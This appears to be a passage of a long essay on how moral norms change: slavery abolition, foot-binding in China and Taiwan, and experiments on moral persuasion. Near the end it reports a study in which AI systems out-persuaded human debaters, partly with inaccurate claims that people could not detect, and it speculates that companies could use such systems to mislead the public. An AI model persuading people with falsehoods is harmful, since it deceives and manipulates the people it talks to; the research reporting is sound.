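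After losing the war, Britons wanted to believe that their empire was still virtuous, and antislavery became a way to show it. Evangelicals used the cause to make piety fashionable, and Quakers used it to strengthen their group identity. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's leading organiser, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think such motives made anyone insincere. In the inequality, the war raised s, the approval people could win by opposing slavery, while m had been fairly high all along. American independence also took many slave owners out of the empire, which weakened the planters' lobby in London.

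The American war explains why the movement arose in Britain and in the 1780s better than Haskell's theory does. In France, where philosophers had attacked slavery just as forcefully, abolition became associated with revolution and bloodshed, and the country ended slavery permanently only in 1848. But the two explanations are compatible. Commerce could have made people feel able to relieve distant suffering, and the American war could have given a particular generation a reason to try.

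Nigel Pleasants argues that moral criticism took hold only once wage labour offered a workable replacement for slavery. He thinks people had supported slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, rather than because they failed to see that it was wrong. This explains why opposition took so long to spread without assuming that earlier generations were morally blind. But English employers had relied on free workers for centuries before 1787. Britons still needed a reason to think that free workers could also grow sugar, and no British colony had shown this on a large scale.

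Economists gave people a reason to believe that free labour could replace slavery. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that slave labour was ultimately the most expensive kind, because people who can't own property have no motive to work hard. He was largely wrong about the sugar colonies. After 1838, many freed people refused to work under plantation conditions, and planters brought in indentured labourers from India. Pleasants may therefore be right that people had to believe in an alternative before they would abandon slavery, but that belief rested on argument at least as much as on experience.

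### Would slavery have ended without the campaign?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that slavery might have survived to this day if abolitionists had failed. He draws on Drescher's evidence that slavery was still profitable and Brown's evidence that the abolitionist campaign needed unusual circumstances. He also denies that history was moving steadily toward free labour, since slavery in China declined and returned several times and Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War. He does not think liberal ideas would have been enough either, because people can live with moral contradictions for a very long time; the United States, for example, was still conscripting men to fight in Vietnam in the 1970s.

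According to Wyman-McCarthy, almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But MacAskill emphasises activists' choices, while Brown emphasises the moment in which they acted. If Brown is right, equally determined activists might have achieved little in 1750.

Brown has given different estimates of how unlikely abolition was. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", while admitting that nobody can prove such a claim. He knew of no slave traders or slaveholding societies that had simply decided to stop. In the Asterisk interview, he said that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but he would not call it unlikely. He thought that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or power.

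Haiti is an exception to that last claim. Its slaves revolted in 1791, defeated French, Spanish and British armies, and won independence in 1804. Several northern American states had also begun to abolish slavery before the London committee first met. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, fifteen years before Britain, but this is weaker evidence of an independent movement because Danish officials expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then pressure smaller countries to do the same.

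Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* accuses MacAskill of crediting moral campaigners with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. He mentions the Jamaican revolt and the compensation, but the criticism of his emphasis is fair. Revolution ended slavery in Haiti and war ended it in the American South, so it might have ended in several places without any British campaign. *What We Owe the Past*, another critique of MacAskill's book, calls his view of history naive and determinist. The charge of determinism is odd, because he argues that abolition could easily have failed.

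Eltis thinks the spread of liberal and free-market ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, though not inevitable, because people who claimed rights for themselves would find it increasingly hard to deny them to slaves. If so, another campaign might have succeeded had Clarkson's failed. The early abolitions in American states where similar ideas were common offer some support for this, but those states had relatively few slaves. In the South, many people with the same ideas about liberty fought a war to keep their slaves.

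We can more easily estimate when slavery might have ended for economic reasons alone. Slave prices in the American plantation societies kept rising in the nineteenth century, which we would not expect if slavery were dying out. Farmers in the American South didn't widely adopt cotton-harvesting machines until after the Second World War. If slavery had lasted there until machines could replace field hands, it would have continued for about another eighty years, and those machines would have done little to free slaves who worked as domestic servants.

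In the British colonies, revolts might have made slavery too expensive to defend well before then. Even so, abolitionists did not expect to win quickly. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led them in Parliament, reportedly said he would be satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

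## What ended foot-binding in China and Taiwan?

From about the tenth century until the twentieth, many Chinese families tightly wrapped their young daughters' feet to keep them small. They usually started when a girl was five or six and continued for up to ten years. The wrapping permanently deformed her feet and made it hard for her to walk far or do heavy work. Historians commonly believe the practice began at court, became a sign of gentility under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and later spread to poorer families (Cheng, Fan and Wu 2021, *Sweet Unbinding*). In the interviews with elderly women that Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018) analysed in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, about a quarter of those with bound feet said their feet had become infected.

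The practice then disappeared within a few decades. Parents in the coastal cities seem to have stopped binding their daughters' feet between 1900 and 1920. The practice lasted longer in inland villages. Of the interviewed women born before 1943, 57 per cent had had their feet bound.

A missionary founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874, and Chinese reformers soon took up the cause. The scholar and official Kang Youwei argued that bound feet shamed China before the West and kept women from contributing to its economy. The imperial court banned the practice in 1898, soon withdrew the ban and reinstated it some years later. After 1911, governments and warlords sent soldiers and inspectors to enforce their own bans. But in the same decades, factories began to make the thread and cloth that girls had made at home, so moral argument and material change can each explain the timing.

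### Why one family could not stop alone

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), Gerry Mackie treats foot-binding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents who disliked it still bound their daughters' feet because they believed respectable families would not accept a bride with natural feet. The social scientist Alice Evans explains in *What led to the demise of foot binding* that, in Mackie's view, bound feet signalled chastity. A family that stopped alone would spare its daughter the pain but might leave her without a husband.

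Members of the associations against foot-binding pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant that daughters with natural feet had potential husbands. Suppose fifty families in a district each have a son to marry, and all of them want a bride with bound feet. A girl with natural feet then has no suitors. If ten of the families take the pledge, she has ten. If those ten families also have about ten daughters between them, they can marry their children to one another. A small group can therefore give up the practice without waiting for the majority, and other parents may join when they see its daughters marrying. Someone has to persuade the founders that binding is wrong, but those who join later may only need to know that their daughters will find husbands.

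This explains how a practice could last for centuries and then collapse, as in the threshold models, but it is less clear that pledges caused the collapse in the countryside. The largest Chinese association, founded in 1897, had about 300,000 members in a country of some 400 million people. Campaigners relied heavily on pamphlets and meetings in towns, while in the rural interviews fewer than 4 per cent of the women said that both they and their fathers had had any education. Villagers may have copied relatives in town who had taken the pledge, but that would be hard to trace.

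### Girls' handwork

*Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), by the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, argues that mothers bound their daughters' feet to keep them sitting at spinning, weaving and other handwork from an early age. Families used or sold what the girls made. When railways, better roads and dredged rivers brought cheap factory goods to local markets, this work lost its value, and parents had less reason to bind. Some women told interviewers that raw cotton eventually sold for more than the thread they could spin from it.

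The evidence comes from interviews with nearly 5,000 women in ten counties of Sichuan province in the early 1990s, and another 2,710 in twenty counties of other inland provinces between 2006 and 2011. Bossen and Gates found that the odds of having had bound feet were 2.144 times as high for girls who earned income from handwork as for girls who did not. Mothers also kept binding their daughters' feet about five years longer where girls earned money from textiles.

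Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips used mostly the same interviews but also adjusted for birth year, family wealth, education and other differences. They report that girls who did handwork for sale, wages or exchange were only 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet. The two analyses seem to differ even more for Sichuan, where Bossen and Gates give a figure of 2.519 and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips give 1.05.

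These results may be closer than they look, because Bossen and Gates compare odds, while Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips appear to compare shares. Suppose 60 of every 100 girls who did no paid handwork had bound feet, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.144 would put the odds for girls who did paid handwork at 3.2, or about 76 girls in 100, which is only 1.27 times as many. If the starting figure were 90 in 100, even an odds ratio of 2.519 would raise it only to about 96, or 1.06 times as many. This difference in measures could explain part of the gap between the results, and the additional controls may explain some of the rest.

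The link between foot-binding and handwork is also uncertain. When Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips checked their results by repeatedly drawing new samples from their data, the link remained strong in Sichuan but was no longer statistically significant in the other provinces. They think this is because the important kinds of handwork differed by region. A more serious problem is that girls with bound feet generally didn't spin more thread per day than other girls, though we might expect them to if binding kept them at work. The causation could also run the other way, since a mother might have set her daughter to spinning because bound feet made the girl less useful in the fields.

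Whether a girl's feet were bound depended more on whether her mother's were bound than on whether the girl did commercial handwork. Mothers may have passed on a belief in foot-binding, but they also passed on the skill of doing it. Some women said they had escaped binding because their mothers had died or remarried and nobody else did it properly.

Among women interviewed outside Sichuan, having heard of a ban on foot-binding as a girl made no detectable difference to whether a woman had had bound feet (p = 0.957). Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips take this as a sign that bans did little to protect rural girls. Many women described letting out their feet to avoid a fine and binding them again once the danger had passed. But mothers decided whether to bind their daughters' feet, and some may have known about bans that they never mentioned to their daughters. The result is also better evidence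 about law than about argument, because a family could know that a ban existed without having heard a reason for it.

### Sugar cane in Taiwan

Taiwan is a better test because a campaign of persuasion had run there for ten years before demand for women's labour rose. Most of the island's people were Hoklo, whose ancestors came from Fujian province and who practised foot-binding. The Hakka, a smaller group mostly from Guangdong, almost never did. The share of Hoklo women with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920.

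Japan took control of Taiwan in 1895. Its officials considered foot-binding a corrupt custom but feared a backlash if they banned it. They published articles on the harm foot-binding did, sent doctors and intellectuals to talk to schoolgirls, and sponsored associations run by local doctors, businessmen and scholars. The 1905 census shows how many women of different ages had bound feet after ten years of this campaign.

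| Age in 1905 | Age when the campaign began | Share with bound feet |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and over | 16 and over | 75–80% |
| 16–20 | 6–10 | 67.9% |
| 11–15 | 1–5 | 54.6% |

Parents had to start binding before a girl was about ten, so the campaign came too late to affect the women aged 26 and over. The rate of foot-binding was more than a quarter lower among girls aged 11 to 15, whose parents had still had time to change their minds. Cheng and colleagues think the campaign was probably responsible. Sugar cane can't have caused this fall, since farmers grew it on only 3.9 per cent of arable land in 1905. This is some of the best evidence that persuasion reduced foot-binding before women's work had changed much. It isn't conclusive, because parents may have been trying to please their new rulers, and Japanese rule changed many other things at the same time.

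The campaign had almost no effect on women whose feet were already bound. By 1905, only 0.7 per cent of them had unbound their feet. Recovery from unbinding was painful and restored only part of a woman's strength and mobility. A mother who decided that binding was harmful could therefore spare her daughter, yet have little reason to unbind her own feet. By 1915, however, 63 per cent of the women who had ever had bound feet had unbound them.

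Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this change to sugar. The colonial government encouraged Japanese companies to build modern refineries, and the companies offered farmers guaranteed prices for cane. According to a 1919 survey, cane required about 79 days of women's work a year, compared with 16 for the same area of rice. Farmers had their wives and daughters work longer and hired women from neighbouring households, so a woman who could walk well and carry loads became more valuable to her family.

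To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues compared about 200 townships. They found that where cane's share of farmland had grown by 10 percentage points more, the share of foot-bound women who had unbound their feet was about 7.5 points higher, after allowing for population, region and other differences. But conservative families might have refused both to try a new crop and to let women unbind their feet, in which case cane and unbinding would have been correlated even if neither affected the other.

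The economists therefore needed an instrument, meaning something that affected how much cane farmers grew but could affect foot-binding only through cane. They chose the narrow-gauge railways that sugar companies built to carry cane to their refineries. These trains carried only cane, whereas an ordinary railway also brings visitors, newspapers and new jobs, any of which might change opinions about foot-binding.

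They then estimated that each additional unit of density in these railways went with a rise of about 0.004 in cane's share of farmland and about 0.008 in the share of bound women who unbound. If the railways affected unbinding only through cane, the effect of cane itself is the second figure divided by the first, which is 1.77 before rounding. An increase of 10 percentage points in cane's share of farmland would thus have raised the share of bound women who unbound by about 18 points. The estimate fell to about 1.4 when Cheng and colleagues weighted every township equally regardless of population, or left out remote townships.

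The instrument has weaknesses. The railway map dates from 1919, so companies may have built some of the lines after the women had unbound their feet. The cane railways also led to refineries, whose managers and wages might have influenced people who never grew cane.

Even if the estimate is right, cane explains only part of the change. In the average township, cane's share of farmland rose from about 5 to 11 per cent between 1905 and 1912. Multiplying that 6-point rise by the estimated 1.77 gives about 11 percentage points of unbinding, but about 60 per cent of bound women unbound. Cane's full effect would be larger if some women unbound because their neighbours had, but most of the unbinding could still have had another cause.

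The law is one possible explanation. Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024) attributes the same 63 per cent to a ban in 1915, which it says forced women to unbind. Cheng and colleagues say that the ban covered the binding of girls and that adult women could keep their feet bound. The government issued the ban in April 1915 and took a census that October, its first since 1905, so the figures can't show how many women had already unbound before the ban. If most unbound afterwards, cane may explain where women complied most readily rather than why they unbound.

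The ban may itself have had an economic purpose. In a thesis on the Taiwanese village of Kio-a-thau, Liu (2005) argues that the colonial state abolished foot-binding to recruit women as workers. In the village's household registers, 47 of the 78 girls born between 1845 and 1894 had bound feet, compared with 7 of the 45 born between 1895 and 1904 and none of the 84 born between 1905 and 1914. The oldest of those 84 girls reached the usual binding age around 1910, which suggests that parents in this village had stopped before the ban.

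Higher demand for women's labour could have led to unbinding because women who earned more had more say at home, or because the work required stronger feet. In their 2021 working paper, the source of the estimates above, the economists could not tell which mattered more. *Sweet unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2022), the journal version, favours the second explanation.

### Marriage and fashion

Sugar cane can help explain why women unbound their feet, but not why families had wanted bound feet. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, trace the practice to competition for husbands. They argue that China's civil service examinations allowed some men to rise far above the families they were born into. Women couldn't take the examinations, so parents bound their daughters' feet to improve the daughters' chances of marrying a man who might rise. Fan and Wu find that binding was more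 common where examination quotas gave men better prospects. They also estimate that land suited to rice, which needed more of women's labour, reduced binding by 5.7 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues caution that an earlier version of this study relied on a small set of archival descriptions of how common binding was in each place.

Fan and Wu, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019), attribute the decline to the abolition of the examinations in 1905, new opportunities for girls, and the rising value of women's labour as the textile industry grew. The end of the examinations can't explain the timing on its own, because they ended throughout China at once, while inland villages gave up binding much later than the coastal cities. But Taiwanese men had largely lost access to the examinations in 1895, and that loss might explain some of the fall in binding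 that Cheng and colleagues credit to the campaign.

The census data from Taiwan also suggest that marriage mattered. Hakka men didn't look for brides with bound feet, and many of them married Hoklo women. In 1905, 77.5 per cent of Hoklo women had bound feet in prefectures with hardly any Hakka, compared with 34.6 per cent where Hakka made up over 40 per cent of the population. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the influence of Hakka in a woman's own village and that of Hakka in neighbouring villages. This fits the marriage explanation, since many people found spouses in nearby villages. If Hoklo women had only been copying the Hakka women they met every day, the Hakka in their own village should have had more influence. But Hoklo families who cared little about foot-binding may also have been more willing to settle among the Hakka.

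The anthropologist Melissa Brown explains in *Study finds foot-binding was driven by economics, not sex and beauty* (2018) that mothers believed binding would help their daughters marry well. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips conclude that, for most women, binding did not significantly affect whether they married or whether they married up. In the Sichuan survey, 34 per cent of women with bound feet married into a better-off family, compared with 30 per cent of women whose feet had never been bound. In Taiwan, however, Hoklo women whose feet had been bound first married at 18.6 on average, nearly two years earlier than those whose feet had not, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that they were more sought after.

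The finding that binding made no significant difference to most women's marriages doesn't refute Mackie's account. If every mother binds her daughter's feet to win her a better husband, no daughter gains an advantage, though a girl with unbound feet might still be at a disadvantage. Mackie also argues that parents stop binding once they expect a daughter with natural feet to find a husband. A greater problem for his account is that women still believed binding improved marriage prospects while the practice was ending.

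In *Footbinding as Fashion* (2018), the anthropologist John Shepherd rejects most other explanations. According to a review in the Taipei Times (2019), he thinks bound feet were simply a standard of fashion, and that women who didn't meet it faced ridicule and loss of status. He tested the idea that binding depended on the kind of farm work women did. Women with bound feet could work more easily in dry fields than in flooded rice paddies, so binding should have been more common in the dry-farming areas of Taiwan, but it wasn't.

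Fashion can explain why families kept up a practice that deprived them of labour, but, like honour in Appiah's account of duelling, it doesn't explain why the standard changed when it did. Shepherd attributes the timing to the campaigns and the bans. His evidence about fields counts against the view that labour needs determined where people practised foot-binding. It counts less against Cheng and colleagues' account, because a practice can spread for reasons of status and still end when families lose too much by keeping it up.

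### What the campaigns added

Foot-binding would probably have ended in the first half of the twentieth century even if nobody had campaigned against it. Cheap cloth was displacing handwork even in villages where hardly any women could read a pamphlet. If the loss of handwork had not ended the practice, the later growth of factories probably would have, since employers had reason to prefer workers who could stand and walk without pain.

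The campaigns probably hastened the end of foot-binding, by years and perhaps by decades in the cities. The first associations formed before imported yarn had displaced much of the handwork, and binding in Taiwan became less common among young girls before the sugar boom. Parents began binding girls' feet when they were five or six, and the damage was partly permanent, so even a ten-year delay would have left another generation of girls with bound feet.

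This judgement could easily be wrong. It relies on a link between handwork and binding that the surveys support only weakly outside Sichuan. Pamphlets, officials, factory cloth and city fashions all reached the villages by the same roads and rivers, so a village that gave up binding soon after a road opened might have been responding to any of them. Better evidence of how strictly inspectors enforced the bans might show that fines did more to end binding than persuasion or the market did.

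Contact with foreign powers may also have caused both the campaigns and the economic changes. Missionaries founded the first associations, military defeats made Chinese reformers worry about how other countries saw China, and foreign trade brought in the yarn that undercut the girls' work. If China had remained closed, foot-binding might have lasted decades longer.

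## Do moral arguments change beliefs and behaviour when they are tested?

Campaigns against foot-binding reached Chinese villages along with factory cloth and government inspectors, so nobody can be sure how many parents the campaigns alone would have persuaded. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving an argument to one group and not to another. Rehren and Blunden examined both the experiments and the historical cases that philosophers cite, and concluded that we don't know whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They considered only direct effects, so even if they are right, moral argument might still change norms indirectly.

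### Small effects in the laboratory

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from trolley problems, which ask whether it is right to let one person die to save five. In some versions, someone has to push a man to his death, while in others he diverts a trolley and one person dies as a side effect. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people who read a pushing version first judged diverting the trolley about half a point more harshly, on a seven-point scale, than people who read about diverting it first. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell take this as evidence of consistency reasoning, since readers seem to bring their two judgements into line.

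Rehren and Blunden note that half a point is less than a tenth of the scale, whereas people who turned against slavery had to reverse their opinion. They also doubt that judgements about trolley dilemmas reveal much about how people come to treat others as equals. Other research on reasoning has similar limits. A review by Rehren found that almost 80 per cent of published studies used dilemmas of this kind. Most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection had no significant effect on people's moral judgements.

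Small effects could still add up. Suppose a man's confidence that a practice is acceptable falls by 2 points out of 100 each time he thinks it through. After 25 occasions, it will be 50 points lower. But if half of the accumulated change wears off before each new occasion, the total drop will never exceed 4 points. Rehren and Blunden found no studies that followed people over time to see whether changes of mind caused by moral reasoning last. They also found no convincing evidence on how often people reason about morality in everyday life.

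### What historical cases can't show

Historians rarely know what individuals believed, so they often rely on what people could have read or heard. This can mislead them, because people don't necessarily learn what is available to them. The internet has given people far more access to scientific information over the past three decades, yet average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

Reverse causation and common causes are a problem even in research on living people. People who spend time with members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but they may have sought contact because they were already less prejudiced. Open-minded people might also read more about strangers and sympathise with them more readily, even if the reading has no effect on their sympathy.

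When learning about other people does change someone's mind, reasoning may not be the cause. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

People can also find an explanation satisfying even if it doesn't say how a change happened. Lewry and Lombrozo, in *Ethical Explanations*, asked 220 Americans to rate explanations for changes such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women. On a scale from 1 to 7, explanations like "because slavery is morally wrong" scored 3.9 on average, and circular ones like "because owning slaves was made illegal" scored 2.7. Participants preferred explanations that cited historical events, but those who believed in moral progress rated the purely moral ones higher than other participants did. A historian who shares that belief may therefore be too quick to accept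 that a practice ended because it was wrong, without asking how its wrongness affected anyone.

Rehren and Blunden go too far when they say the existing evidence should not change anyone's estimate at all. The early fall in foot-binding among young girls in Taiwan, for example, makes it somewhat more likely that persuasion worked there. Materialists would also find Rehren and Blunden's standards hard to meet. To show that falling costs ended a practice, a historian would ideally know that the families who gave it up were those whose costs had fallen, and such records are rare.

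### A class on eating meat

University courses allow a more realistic test than trolley problems, because students hear ordinary moral arguments and then make everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. During one week, about half of the students read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other students did the same with an article and a film about giving to charity.

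Of the three philosophers, Singer and Cokelet expected the students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because his earlier research suggested that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues. The three checked 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 students, focusing on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks.

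| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Larger purchases with meat, before the class | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Larger purchases with meat, after the class | 45.3% | 51.9% |

Students who had studied meat ethics gave up roughly one in eight of their larger meat purchases. The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks.

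Other results were less encouraging. The researchers also gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes. Only 10 per cent of the students who used it chose a meal without meat, whichever topic they had studied. Too few students used their vouchers to rule out an effect of about six percentage points, so this result doesn't contradict the receipts. The article on charity argued that people should give money away instead of spending it on luxuries, but it may have backfired, since the students who read it were less inclined to avoid luxuries than those who had studied meat.

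*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study with similar results. This time all 730 students discussed eating meat, and about half saw the film in class. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases. Meat's share stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the classes. But the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the classes, so they had about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first study. They had also hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the dining halls.

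It is unclear how much of the change came from argument. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the first study were vegetarians. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence had the greatest effect and rational argument the least, while his co-authors thought argument had a larger effect than he did. In the second study, the film made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Students whose teaching assistant told them he or she ate meat also became more critical of eating it. Both findings suggest that the arguments had some effect of their own.

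But social influence mattered too. At the end of each discussion, students could pledge anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39 per cent did so, but the share in each group ranged from 5 to 79 per cent, even though all of them had read the same article. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they had decided to pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

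### Other attempts to reduce meat eating

The economists Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante ran a similar trial with 215 students at Occidental College in California. Some economics classes heard a talk on how meat affects the climate and health. According to The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, these students became 4.6 percentage points less likely to buy a meal with meat, and the change remained statistically significant over the full academic year. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues say the same students slowly returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year. Both can be true if the students bought less meat on average over the year but most of the reduction came early. Since the talk covered health as well as climate, some students may have eaten less meat for their own health.

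*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), a meta-analysis of randomised trials, put the average effect at 0.07 standard deviations. If the number of meat portions people eat in a week has a standard deviation of five, that is about a third of a portion a week. The trials tested menu changes as well as persuasion, and no approach had strong evidence that it worked. Efforts to reduce only red and processed meat had a larger effect, 0.25, according to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*, but people may have eaten more chicken and fish instead.

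Reviewers disagreed about the quality of this work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* (2025) praised the statistics but criticised the search for trials, which relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2* of the same paper, was harsher, objecting that small studies had been excluded and many of the effect sizes guessed. These faults make the exact average doubtful, but the Riverside result still looks unusually good beside it, and campaigners shouldn't expect every class or leaflet to do as well.

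### Arguments and stories on the doorstep

Attitudes toward other people may respond to moral argument differently from diet, which is a personal habit as well as a moral question. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether a conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people among 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. Three months later, the voters who had talked about transgender people were still less prejudiced than the comparison group.

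These conversations resemble consistency reasoning, because they invite a voter to judge someone else's treatment by how he feels about his own. But they also involve sympathy and a polite stranger who listens. Kalla and Broockman separated these elements in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), which reports three experiments with 6,869 voters. In one, canvassers who only gave arguments about unauthorised immigrants had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, exclusionary attitudes fell slightly and stayed lower for at least four months.

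Ordinary political campaigning is even less persuasive. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that visits, calls and advertisements had no effect on which candidate people chose. Some campaigns persuaded voters they contacted long before election day, but the effect faded. By the time of an election, most voters have a party and have already heard the arguments. Campaigners may have a better chance of persuading people about a proposed norm that few have thought about, at least until opponents respond.

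### When a court changes the rule

Governments and courts can change a rule without persuading everyone it affects. In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry in every state. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, people thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own attitudes had not changed.

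The ruling changed what people expected of one another but did not change their conviction, m in the inequality m + s·p ≥ c. It therefore worked more like the survey figures economists showed to Saudi husbands than like a moral argument. The Court published its reasons, but people could learn of the decision from a headline without reading them.

Over a longer period, attitudes may follow a change in the law. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) used about a million responses to an online test of bias, collected over twelve years in which states legalised same-sex marriage at different times. Bias against gay people was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast after a state legalised same-sex marriage. In the 15 states that did so only when the Supreme Court forced them to, bias rose after the ruling.

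The differences between these groups of states make it hard to isolate the effect of legalisation itself. Legislators and judges may have acted first where opinion was about to change faster anyway, and historians face the same problem of reverse causation. The people who took the test were also volunteers. But the rise in bias elsewhere suggests that a law can provoke resentment where local people see it as imposed from outside. Tankard and Paluck's national figures could also mask opposite changes in different states.

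### Persuasion by AI

If argument usually has small effects, one reason might be that most people argue badly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive skilled arguers can be. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something neutral. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policies.

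| Persuader | Average shift toward the policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive largely because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

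Conversations with more factual claims tended to persuade people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. This is a problem for the view that norms improve because better arguments win. The experiment shows that giving people many apparent reasons can change their minds, but not that people are good at recognising which reasons are sound.

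These results also seem to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's, because human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The subject may explain the difference, since learning new facts might change a person's view of a tax more easily than it changes a prejudice. Strangers talking by text may also find it harder to build the trust that a canvasser can build at the door.

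Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The average shift after talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift after talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. This is some of the evidence on persistence that Rehren and Blunden said was missing, although it concerns political opinions rather than moral reasoning in particular.

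In another experiment, AI persuasion also affected small charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

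### Would better persuasion change a norm?

As Bicchieri's bribery example shows, a campaign could change many people's opinions and still leave a norm in place, because each person also has to expect enough others to act differently before changing their own behaviour.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to follow a proposed norm. Her cost of following it, c, is 6, and s is 8. Her conviction, m, is 2, and she expects 40 per cent of her neighbours to follow the norm. The left side of the inequality is 2 + 3.2, or 5.2, so she doesn't follow it. A persuasive conversation then raises her conviction to 3, which brings the left side to 6.2, and she starts. If the effect fades as much as it did in the AI experiment, her conviction will be only about 2.15 ten months later. The left side will be 5.35, and she will stop.

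If the same campaign has persuaded enough of her neighbours that she expects half of them to follow the norm, the left side will be 6.15 and she will continue. A short burst of persuasion could therefore establish a norm that lasts after most of the conviction has faded, while the same number of conversations spread over ten years might achieve nothing. But she has to be able to see what her neighbours do. In the AI experiments, each person talked privately with a stranger and learned nothing about what other participants had concluded. If an AI system persuaded a million people in this way, each of them would have to guess what the others believed, as the Saudi husbands did.

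Moral arguments may have a different effect when other people are listening. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat moral talk as a form of social sanctioning. On their view, a person who calls something immoral is telling others that the norm against it is especially important and applies very widely. Doing so could change what bystanders expect even if it persuades nobody, and an experiment with one listener at a time would miss that effect. The student who stood up to pledge may have influenced the class in this way.

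Leibo and colleagues also give an example of a change that didn't require people to share a belief. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle, New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the legal status of a person. The law recognises the river as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori, and so gave two legal traditions a common way to govern it. It doesn't claim that the river is conscious. Someone who doubts that a river can be anyone's ancestor can still accept that people have duties toward it.

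Opponents of a contested norm can also hire persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that power could go to whoever can afford the most capable AI systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their systems will argue for. Equally persuasive systems on both sides may partly cancel out, but if only one side has them, it may not be the side with the better case. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive precaution could use them to persuade the public that the precaution was unnecessary, and would lose little persuasive power if some of its claims were false.

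## How were safety norms established in factories, laboratories and the chemical industry?

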